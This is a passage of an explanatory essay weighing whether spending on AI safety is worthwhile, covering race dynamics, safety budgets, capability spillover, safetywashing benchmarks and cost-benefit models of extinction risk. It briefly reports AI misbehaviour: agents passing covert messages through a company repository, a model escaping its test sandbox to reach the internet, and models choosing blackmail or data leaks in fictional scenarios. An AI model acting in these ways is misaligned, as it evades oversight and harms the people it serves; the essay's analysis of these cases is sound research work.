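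Other work reaches conflicting conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This can happen, for example, when each expects the other to cause the disaster anyway, so its size doesn't affect their choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the table above. It argues that racing raises several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller gains than its supporters expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

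These disagreements come largely from assumptions about the size of the prize and the risk, which nobody has measured. The models therefore show how competition could suppress safety work, but not how much it does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about behaviour from a laboratory game. Pairs of participants played rival companies for an average of ten rounds and chose safe or unsafe development. Falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Executives face much larger stakes than volunteers, but industry insiders told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the real race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

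### People, money and computing power

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations concerned with AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was about 400. These counts leave out many academics and include some people who spend only part of their time on safety. From 2021 to 2025, OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees to about 3,000.

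Spending figures are much less reliable. Greaves and MacAskill cited spending of under $30 million a year by the field's main foundation. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online reference page, puts all spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for capabilities. The upper safety estimate is about 40 times what the foundation spent, but much of the difference comes from counting a whole field instead of one donor. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, though much of that pays for serving customers.

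Computing power gives the most direct comparison inside a company. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Bengio and others asked for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety, more than five times that share. If research takes 73% of computing, as the accounts Gan cites suggest, Anthropic's 6% is about 4% of its total computing, close to the 5% he assumed.

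One week at one company is a small sample, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Still, Anthropic says it expects its measurements would shift if developers coordinated on pacing. That suggests competition affects how the company uses its resources, as the race models predict.

By the logarithmic rule, another researcher adds far less to a field of 1,100 people than to a field of ten. But researchers' effort is spread very unevenly across the field. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, 457 were about alignment training, and only nine were about control, which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Some of that gap exists because much control research appears in reports and blog posts instead. A newcomer could still have a much larger counterfactual effect in one part of the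 field than in another.

### What companies leave undone

Developers have the strongest reasons to fix faults that their customers notice. They will keep working to make models follow instructions, finish tasks honestly and not leak customers' data, so a donor who pays for more of this work adds little. Cheating rates still varied widely in Gray Swan's test, so the market hasn't produced uniform results.

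The incentive to prevent misuse is weaker, because most victims are not customers and false alarms annoy customers. Companies have still built expensive classifiers to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. Fear of lawsuits, regulation and disgrace probably explains some of this, as does sincere concern among their staff. Outside testers keep finding ways past the safeguards, so they evidently add something that the companies' own work did not.

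Companies have the least reason to do work that delays a product, helps rivals or reveals bad news. Such work includes looking for rare failures that would never affect ordinary sales, publishing near misses, giving outsiders enough access to contradict the company, and preparing society to withstand attacks that use someone else's model.

OpenAI's response to its own agents may be an example. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had been using one of OpenAI's software repositories to pass messages to each other, and had overloaded it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, patched the flaw and reported it to the vendor. But Mowshowitz inferred that the company then kept training the same models, which had spent months learning to succeed with the help of those messages. Repairing the repository protected OpenAI's business, whereas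 going back to an earlier version of the models would have slowed it down in the race. Clark cautions that he has no inside knowledge and asks OpenAI to disclose what it did.

Effort also varies greatly between companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades depend partly on what companies disclose. Still, the differences should be smaller if commercial pressure alone were enough to make developers careful.

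A few careless developers can account for most of the danger. Suppose that four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance. The combined risk is 13.5%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers it only to 11.8%, while making the fifth as careful as the others lowers it to 4.9%. The careless company may be too far behind to build the most dangerous systems, in which case its risk is smaller than its safety grade suggests. But if it is close to the frontier, its rivals' voluntary efforts will do little to protect the public from it, but a law that binds every developer could do much more.

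## Whether the effort can make things worse

Work that nobody else would have done can still leave the world worse off. Premise 5 is that effort to make AI safer does not do more harm than good. Some critics think that even technically successful safety research does more harm than good.

### The doomed rock climber

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so the friend should refuse.

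Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: an AI system will at some point cause a disaster, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
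4. Common decency: people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

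Optimists deny that safety efforts are certain to fail. Making disasters rarer is not enough to support that view, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that it can, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, which they call bottlenecking. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, while doing damage requires none, which they call the perfection barrier. And if AI strengthens protection and danger equally, random fluctuations will eventually put danger ahead.

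Holists object to looking only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but you should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but they think AI is different because nobody can be sure that the larger disasters will happen regardless. A superintelligent system might ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants. This answer fits badly with their first premise, because if AI might end up ignoring us, safeguards that get us safely to that point could avoid the failure altogether.

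Other holists expect people to learn from a serious failure. The reply is that if chalk makes each climb worse, it also makes a series of climbs worse. Still others expect AI's benefits to outweigh the disaster, and the reply is that an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Mitigators accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber who is going to fall. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also delay some failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both delay failure and limit its damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall. Such measures could be a good idea.

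### How certain failure has to be

Suppose a disaster would kill 1 million people without a safeguard, but the safeguard only delays it until AI is more powerful. The table gives the expected deaths under invented assumptions.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is certain either way; the later disaster kills 1.5 million | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| The safeguard cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 10%; the later disaster kills 1.5 million | 200,000 | 150,000 |
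| The safeguard cuts the chance from 20% to 10%; the later disaster kills 10 million | 200,000 | 1 million |

If failure is certain even with a safeguard, the safeguard can only postpone it, and does harm if it increases the damage at all. A safeguard that can prevent failure helps if it reduces the probability of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage. If the damage grows by half, as in the first two rows, a safeguard that cut the chance of failure from 100% to 60% would do more good than harm.

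The last row shows that the argument can hold without certainty if the damage grows fast enough. But once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, the possible death toll can't grow any further, so lowering the chance of failure can only reduce expected deaths. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that a cap on damage would limit their argument, though they think AI might do worse things than kill us.

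Some well-informed people think extinction is far from certain. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of its probability in January from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The first premise is easier to accept because it defines a disaster as one that kills 10,000 people, which is much more likely than extinction. But people would also have more opportunity to respond to a disaster of that size before a larger one.

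Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) later published the argument in *Philosophical Studies*. Rory Svarc argues that a companion paper, on how humanity might survive AI, fails to show that very powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about alignment, including the worry that such systems will form goals that conflict with ours. If Svarc is right, the climber's fall is also less certain. By contrast, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no view on whether each layer of protection will hold should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to one another.

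One of the best objections came from a reader in an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, who pointed out that it overlooks pausing. Unlike chalk, which helps a climber go higher, a pause keeps her where she is. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. So even if the argument is sound, it counts against safeguards that help developers keep advancing AI, and it may support slowing them down.

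### Whether safety research hastened ChatGPT

Safety research can also directly speed up advances in AI capabilities, an effect called capability spillover. The best-known dispute about this effect concerns training on human preferences, which began as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT possible.

Christiano, who led much of that research, defended it shortly after ChatGPT's release in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method's technical name.) He argued that others would have developed the method anyway, and that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers needed to solve the easy problems before they could study harder ones, such as models that mislead the people judging them. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI a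 few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to the training method. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion added 2–5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and because the release had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

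Microsoft later launched a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that seemed to have had no training of this kind. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it commercially unviable. This suggests that the method mattered more than Christiano thought, but it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

If a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), losing 1 to 4 weeks would raise it by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and losing 8 to 16 weeks would raise it by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The work was worthwhile only if its safety benefits exceed its share of that increase, and nobody has measured those benefits.

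*What just happened?*, a critique by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that the spillover went well beyond one method. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models, arguing partly that safety researchers needed a model that could converse meaningfully about human values. Other researchers justified WebGPT, which could look things up online, as a way to make models more honest, and ChatGPT grew out of it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start DeepMind's first large language model. This is a critic's account, partly from memory, and it doesn't show how long the same advances would have taken without these people.

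The critique is more persuasive about their reasoning. Christiano and others argued that holding back progress would create an "overhang", in which unused potential builds up and makes later progress more abrupt. People used this argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and wider public awareness, each time assuming that something else, usually the supply of chips, would limit progress later. Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, in which case the supply of chips may not limit progress.

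But spillover can also help, because a safeguard that improves the product can spread to careless companies without a law requiring it, as training on human preferences did. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that researchers should make safety techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, because developers in several countries now build frontier AI and we are only as safe as the least safe model.

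### Safety scores that measure capability

If much safety research is really capability research, more capable models should also score better on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do.

They took 26 chat models and combined 12 ordinary tests, of things like mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. The score is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

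ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, n is the number of models, and there are no ties. Identical rankings give +100% and opposite rankings give −100%. A higher score always means a safer model.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | +82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +81% |
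| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +79% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | +33% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The choice of formula can also matter. On the same test, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 96% correlation because it also rewards correct answers.

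A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on the test, so the problem will probably shrink without much help. It doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable. The negative correlations are more worrying because, as these models became more capable, they flattered users more and knew more about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce dangerous weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

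Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to do better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, but the samples are too small to say whether the relationship really changed. On one of the safety benchmarks, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" without reading it would have outscored five of the 21 models tested.

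Models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict. So some safety work is clearly separate from capability work, although the label "safety" does not reliably identify it.

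### The race to the top

Concern about AI also helped create some of the companies now racing to build it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but the same concern helped create Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to focus more on safety.

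Amodei defends this as a "race to the top", arguing that if someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful company at the frontier can set norms that its rivals feel pressure to follow. David Bau had long found this argument a little convenient. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview made the case for restraint much clearer. In testing, the model broke out of its restricted environment, reached the open internet and emailed a researcher. Anthropic held back the general release and gave security teams early access, despite fierce competition with OpenAI.

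Bau's example shows that a company can give up revenue out of caution. But Anthropic had still trained the model, and rivals learned from its announcement that such a model was possible.

Whether a careful new company reduces the total risk depends on how it affects the others. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19%. A third developer with a risk of only 2% raises the total to 20.6% if the others don't change. If its example leads them to cut their risk to 8% each, the total falls to 17.1%. If the extra competition raises their risk to 12% each, the total rises to 24.1%. The newcomer does more good than harm only if it brings each rival's risk below about 9% or replaces a more dangerous company.

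There is some evidence of good influence. OpenAI signed up outside assessors two months after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, though with less access than he proposed. There is also reason to expect bad influence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%. Once both had done so, they were more likely to continue.

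Helping the most careful developer can also make things worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government subsidy for one company's computing power. In the model, the subsidy often makes everyone safer if the company is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often do harm if the company is only somewhat more safety-conscious. A talented engineer's choice of where to work may have similar effects. *What just happened?* adds that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now gives as a reason for taking part.

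### Hype and concentrated power

A warning that AI could end the world also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which investors want to hear. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction generally causes investment. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is evidence only that warnings inspired a few people who went on to found companies and attract money, but those few may matter more than millions of readers who are merely frightened.

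One way to judge a company's warning is by what the company gave up to act on it. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, saying people might misuse it. Bau calls this "theater" because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless and OpenAI had nothing at stake. The episode is still in dispute. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's later account of the launch. Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos, but scarcity also attracts publicity, so even a warning that requires sacrifice can be partly marketing.

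Warnings can also justify giving a few people more control. If a model is too dangerous for general use, somebody has to decide who may have it, and with Mythos the company that built the model decided. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough, so they end up deciding which risks the rest of society should tolerate. The paper accepts that such safeguards are necessary, but argues that incident reports should record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

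Governments present a similar danger. An agency that can stop any dangerous training run could also stop its political opponents from using AI, and companies might capture the agency. Having fewer developers may reduce the pressure to rush, as in the race models, but it would give each developer more power. Some measures largely avoid this trade-off. A duty to report incidents gives nobody control over AI, and a limit that applies equally to every developer concentrates power less than licensing only a few.

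### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a general answer to these worries. Societies would try to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. By this standard, safety research that also contributes somewhat to dangerous technology can still be worthwhile, provided it contributes more to safety.

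Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 140 weeks and a reliable alignment method in 150, ten weeks too late. Now suppose a research project brings the method forward by 30 weeks and dangerous AI forward by 10. The method would then arrive in week 120, ten weeks before dangerous AI arrives in week 130.

But protection may require more than one thing. If society also needs a law that will take 135 weeks to pass, the project makes that law five weeks late instead of five weeks early. Spillover shortens the time everyone else has, including people whose work the project doesn't speed up.

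Protective work is hard to tell apart from dangerous work. A tool that finds flaws in software helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Research on supervising systems smarter than their supervisors often uses hard question-answering tests, and scores on the two that Ren and colleagues examined had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capability. An AI system that can automate alignment research can probably also do capability research.

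Researchers also have a stake in whether the effort makes things worse. *What just happened?* compares them to investors who think the stock market is a bubble but plan to sell just before it bursts. It advises people to choose research as if many others will copy their choice. One safety researcher joining a frontier company might do no harm, but a thousand joining for the same reason could speed up the race considerably.

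Developers can partly check whether a safety technique also increases capability by applying it to a fixed model and testing both safety and capability before and after. Classifiers against biological weapons do well by this standard, since they make the model slightly less useful and more expensive to run. Removing dangerous material from the training data and better protecting models against theft also seem to add little directly to capability.

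Such a test can't detect the effect that Cappelen and his co-authors worry about, because even a safeguard with no spillover can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. If the company would have released the model anyway, the safeguard is almost entirely beneficial. Otherwise, it may have increased the danger, because without it the model would not have been released at all.

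## How much the effort is worth

An effort that makes AI safer can still cost more than it is worth. Premise 6 therefore depends on how much danger a given sum of money removes and how much that reduction is worth. Estimating this takes only a few numbers, but nobody has measured the most important ones.

### Counting future generations

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, which they regard as a highly conservative figure. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The absolute reduction in risk is then

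0.1% × 1% = 0.001%,

or one in 100,000. The value of that reduction depends on how many people would otherwise live. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ future lives, which is ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

One in 100,000 of 10¹⁴ lives is a billion lives, so on the restricted estimate each $100 saves 100 lives on average. On the main estimate, it saves a trillion. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Spending on AI therefore looks 4,000 times better even on the restricted estimate.

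If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same $1 billion saves 80,000 lives on average, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of the figure for bednets. But the 0.1% is deliberately low. With the 5% that the median researcher gave in the survey Bengio cites, the $1 billion would save 0.4 lives per $100, or 16 times the figure for bednets.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on future generations in this way, because the same reasoning would justify reducing the risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They think governments don't need this reasoning, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

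### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but this response shows that societies will pay a lot to avoid risks of this size. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

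In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. Extinction can happen once, at the end of the period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the person's own remaining life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Another dollar of mitigation costs u′(c) in present benefit and gains −δ′(x) × βV in expected future benefit. The best level of spending makes the two equal:

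u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

The left side is mitigation spending relative to consumption, with s as the share of income that goes to mitigation. On the right, η is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180 for v. The result is

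0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on reducing the risk.

A fuller version of the model specifies how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)].

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

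Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero.

### When the best spending is zero

Spending nothing is best in Jones's model when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. WTP, or willingness to pay, is what people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, ξ would be 0.1 and the left side 0.6, and the best spending would be zero.

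This is a precise statement of the objection that AI risk is intractable. The danger and the value of a life are the same in both cases. Someone can believe that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years and still reasonably refuse to pay for mitigation if the money would reduce the risk too little.

However, the baseline result looks wrong. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the effect on the risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. Counting the cost for all ten years removes T from the condition. The left side then becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best spending in the baseline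 case is zero.

In the corrected model, mitigation is still worthwhile if the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the other inputs unchanged. At a 5% risk, the optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. The simpler calculation also still supports spending, but a smaller amount. Its 1.8% is the total worth spending, as a share of one year's consumption, so over ten years it comes to about $100 per person per year. That would be about $34 billion a year for the United States alone, while the whole world spends roughly $1 billion on AI safety. But this calculation assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, so it can't be used to show that mitigation works.

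### The price of a guarantee

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to remove the risk entirely. They compare a world in which advanced AI safely makes everyone richer with one in which it might kill everyone at the start. In one version of their model, the fraction of consumption that the planner would keep is

e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)),

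where p is the risk, C₀ is present consumption relative to subsistence, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the bracket comes to about 20.8. To remove a 10% risk, the planner would keep 12.5% of consumption and give up the other 87.5%, every year, forever. Even if the risks were only a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

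Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year. People would be back to today's standard of living in about seven years. A more serious limitation is that the calculation doesn't account for how effective the effort would be. It estimates how much people would give up for a guarantee that nobody can offer, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on research that might fail.

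Growiec and Prettner also find that, with a degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner should develop such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 0.28%. The threshold is this low because extinction ends people's lives, while extra wealth adds less and less to lives that are already comfortable.

### How much danger a dollar removes

The estimates differ by a factor of about 800 on how much of the risk $1 billion removes. Greaves and MacAskill assume that it removes 1%. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.0012%, and a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes a quarter.

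Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, $1 billion of spending breaks even if it saves 100 lives on average. If there is a 1% risk that all 340 million Americans die, the spending has to remove about 0.003% of that risk to break even. Jones's baseline is less than half that amount, while Greaves and MacAskill's assumption is more than 300 times that amount.

No experiment has settled which is closer. OpenAI and Apollo measured a thirtyfold fall in covert actions, but nobody knows how to convert that into a change in the probability of extinction. Gan, in modeling computing power, also had to assume how much danger safety research removes. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts two question marks beside Jones's 0.01 and asks what the investment would consist of.

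Jones's baseline is probably too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. His formula makes the thousandth billion almost as effective as the first, but returns in a growing field usually fall much faster. For the same reason, Greaves and MacAskill's 1% can't continue for long. The case for spending several times today's amount is therefore much stronger than the case for spending several per cent of GDP.

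Lashkari also points out that many proposals for reducing the danger would slow AI development. Their cost would include delays to products and medical advances, just as the cost of Covid-19 was mostly lost economic activity. A large percentage of GDP makes more sense as an estimate of how much delay is worth accepting than as a research budget, since it would be hard to find enough qualified people to spend that much.

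Jones also doesn't say which body would make the investment. Chevalier (2025) notes this in *Existential AI risk*, while agreeing with Jones that society should invest significantly. If national governments pay and count only the benefits to their own citizens, the American government will count about 4% of the people its spending protects.

### Guesses about the risk

The probability of catastrophe has no statistical basis either. Growiec and Prettner say there are no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to infer it, and expert guesses run from about zero to almost 100%. They split the probability into four parts: that AI able to do every job arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that they are aligned at first but later go wrong without anyone being able to correct them (p₄). The probability of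 doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. If p₁ is 20% and the other three are each 10%, the result is 0.38%. The formula helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't provide evidence for any of the four numbers. Choosing 50% for each isn't a neutral way to express ignorance, because dividing the story into more steps would change the answer.

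Surveys of researchers may be biased. Lashkari lists overconfidence and question framing among the possible biases, and quotes a former president of a leading AI association who complained that many questions in one large survey took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

Some critics conclude that such numbers shouldn't appear in the same calculation as those for bednets. Researchers estimate what bednets achieve by counting deaths, whereas the figures for AI are opinions. An average can hide this difference, because "100 lives per $100" looks as precise as "0.025 lives per $100".

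The reply is that a government has to choose some budget, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. In his slides, Lashkari praises Jones for working on an important problem despite the lack of data. Greaves and MacAskill claim that only unreasonably pessimistic figures would reverse their result, such as a risk of only 0.001%, with $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that. On their restricted estimate, $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bednets.

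That reply works only if we assume a very large number of future lives. If we count only people now alive, Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures already favour bednets. Almost all of their margin for error comes from the 10¹⁴ future lives they count.

### How many people the future holds

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates of future lives are far too high. One of his objections is that even if people prevent an AI catastrophe this century, something else could end humanity in the next century or the one after, so preventing the catastrophe doesn't give humanity a million years. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity survives for (1 − r)/r further centuries on average, which is only four if r is 20%.

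The table applies Thorstad's revised population figures to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Chance of extinction in each century | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1 |
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 |

Thorstad also objects to treating a reduction in total risk over a very long period as small. Bostrom calculated the value of reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point when humanity might otherwise last a billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-millionth of one percent chance of surviving a billion years, the risk in every century would have to be no more than about two in a million. People today may be able to reduce the risk in this century, but they have much less control over the risk in the next ten million centuries.

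Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates such as 10¹⁴ assume the population stays near what the Earth can support, yet fertility is falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection in which women eventually have 1.66 children each on average, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On that projection, $100 spent on AI would save 0.02 to 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on bednets.

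The last row of the table is harsher than it needs to be, because it combines a 20% risk of extinction with an AI risk of only 0.1%. People who think the total is that high usually think AI accounts for much of it. Ord, for instance, put the total at about one in six by 2100 and AI's share at about one in ten. In Thorstad's model, removing a fraction f of this century's AI risk adds

n × f × b / r

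lives, where n is the number of lives per century, b is the AI risk and r is the total risk. If AI makes up half of the total, b/r is one half however high the total is. With ten billion lives per century, and $1 billion removing 1% of the AI risk, $100 saves 5 lives. Thorstad's correction brings the benefit down from astronomical to merely very large, and the 1% again becomes the most important assumption.

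Another reply, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Surviving this century would then secure a long future, perhaps because the world had entered one of the good persistent states that Greaves and MacAskill describe. But anyone who relies on this hypothesis has to explain why the risk would fall and stay low, when new technologies have so far created new risks.

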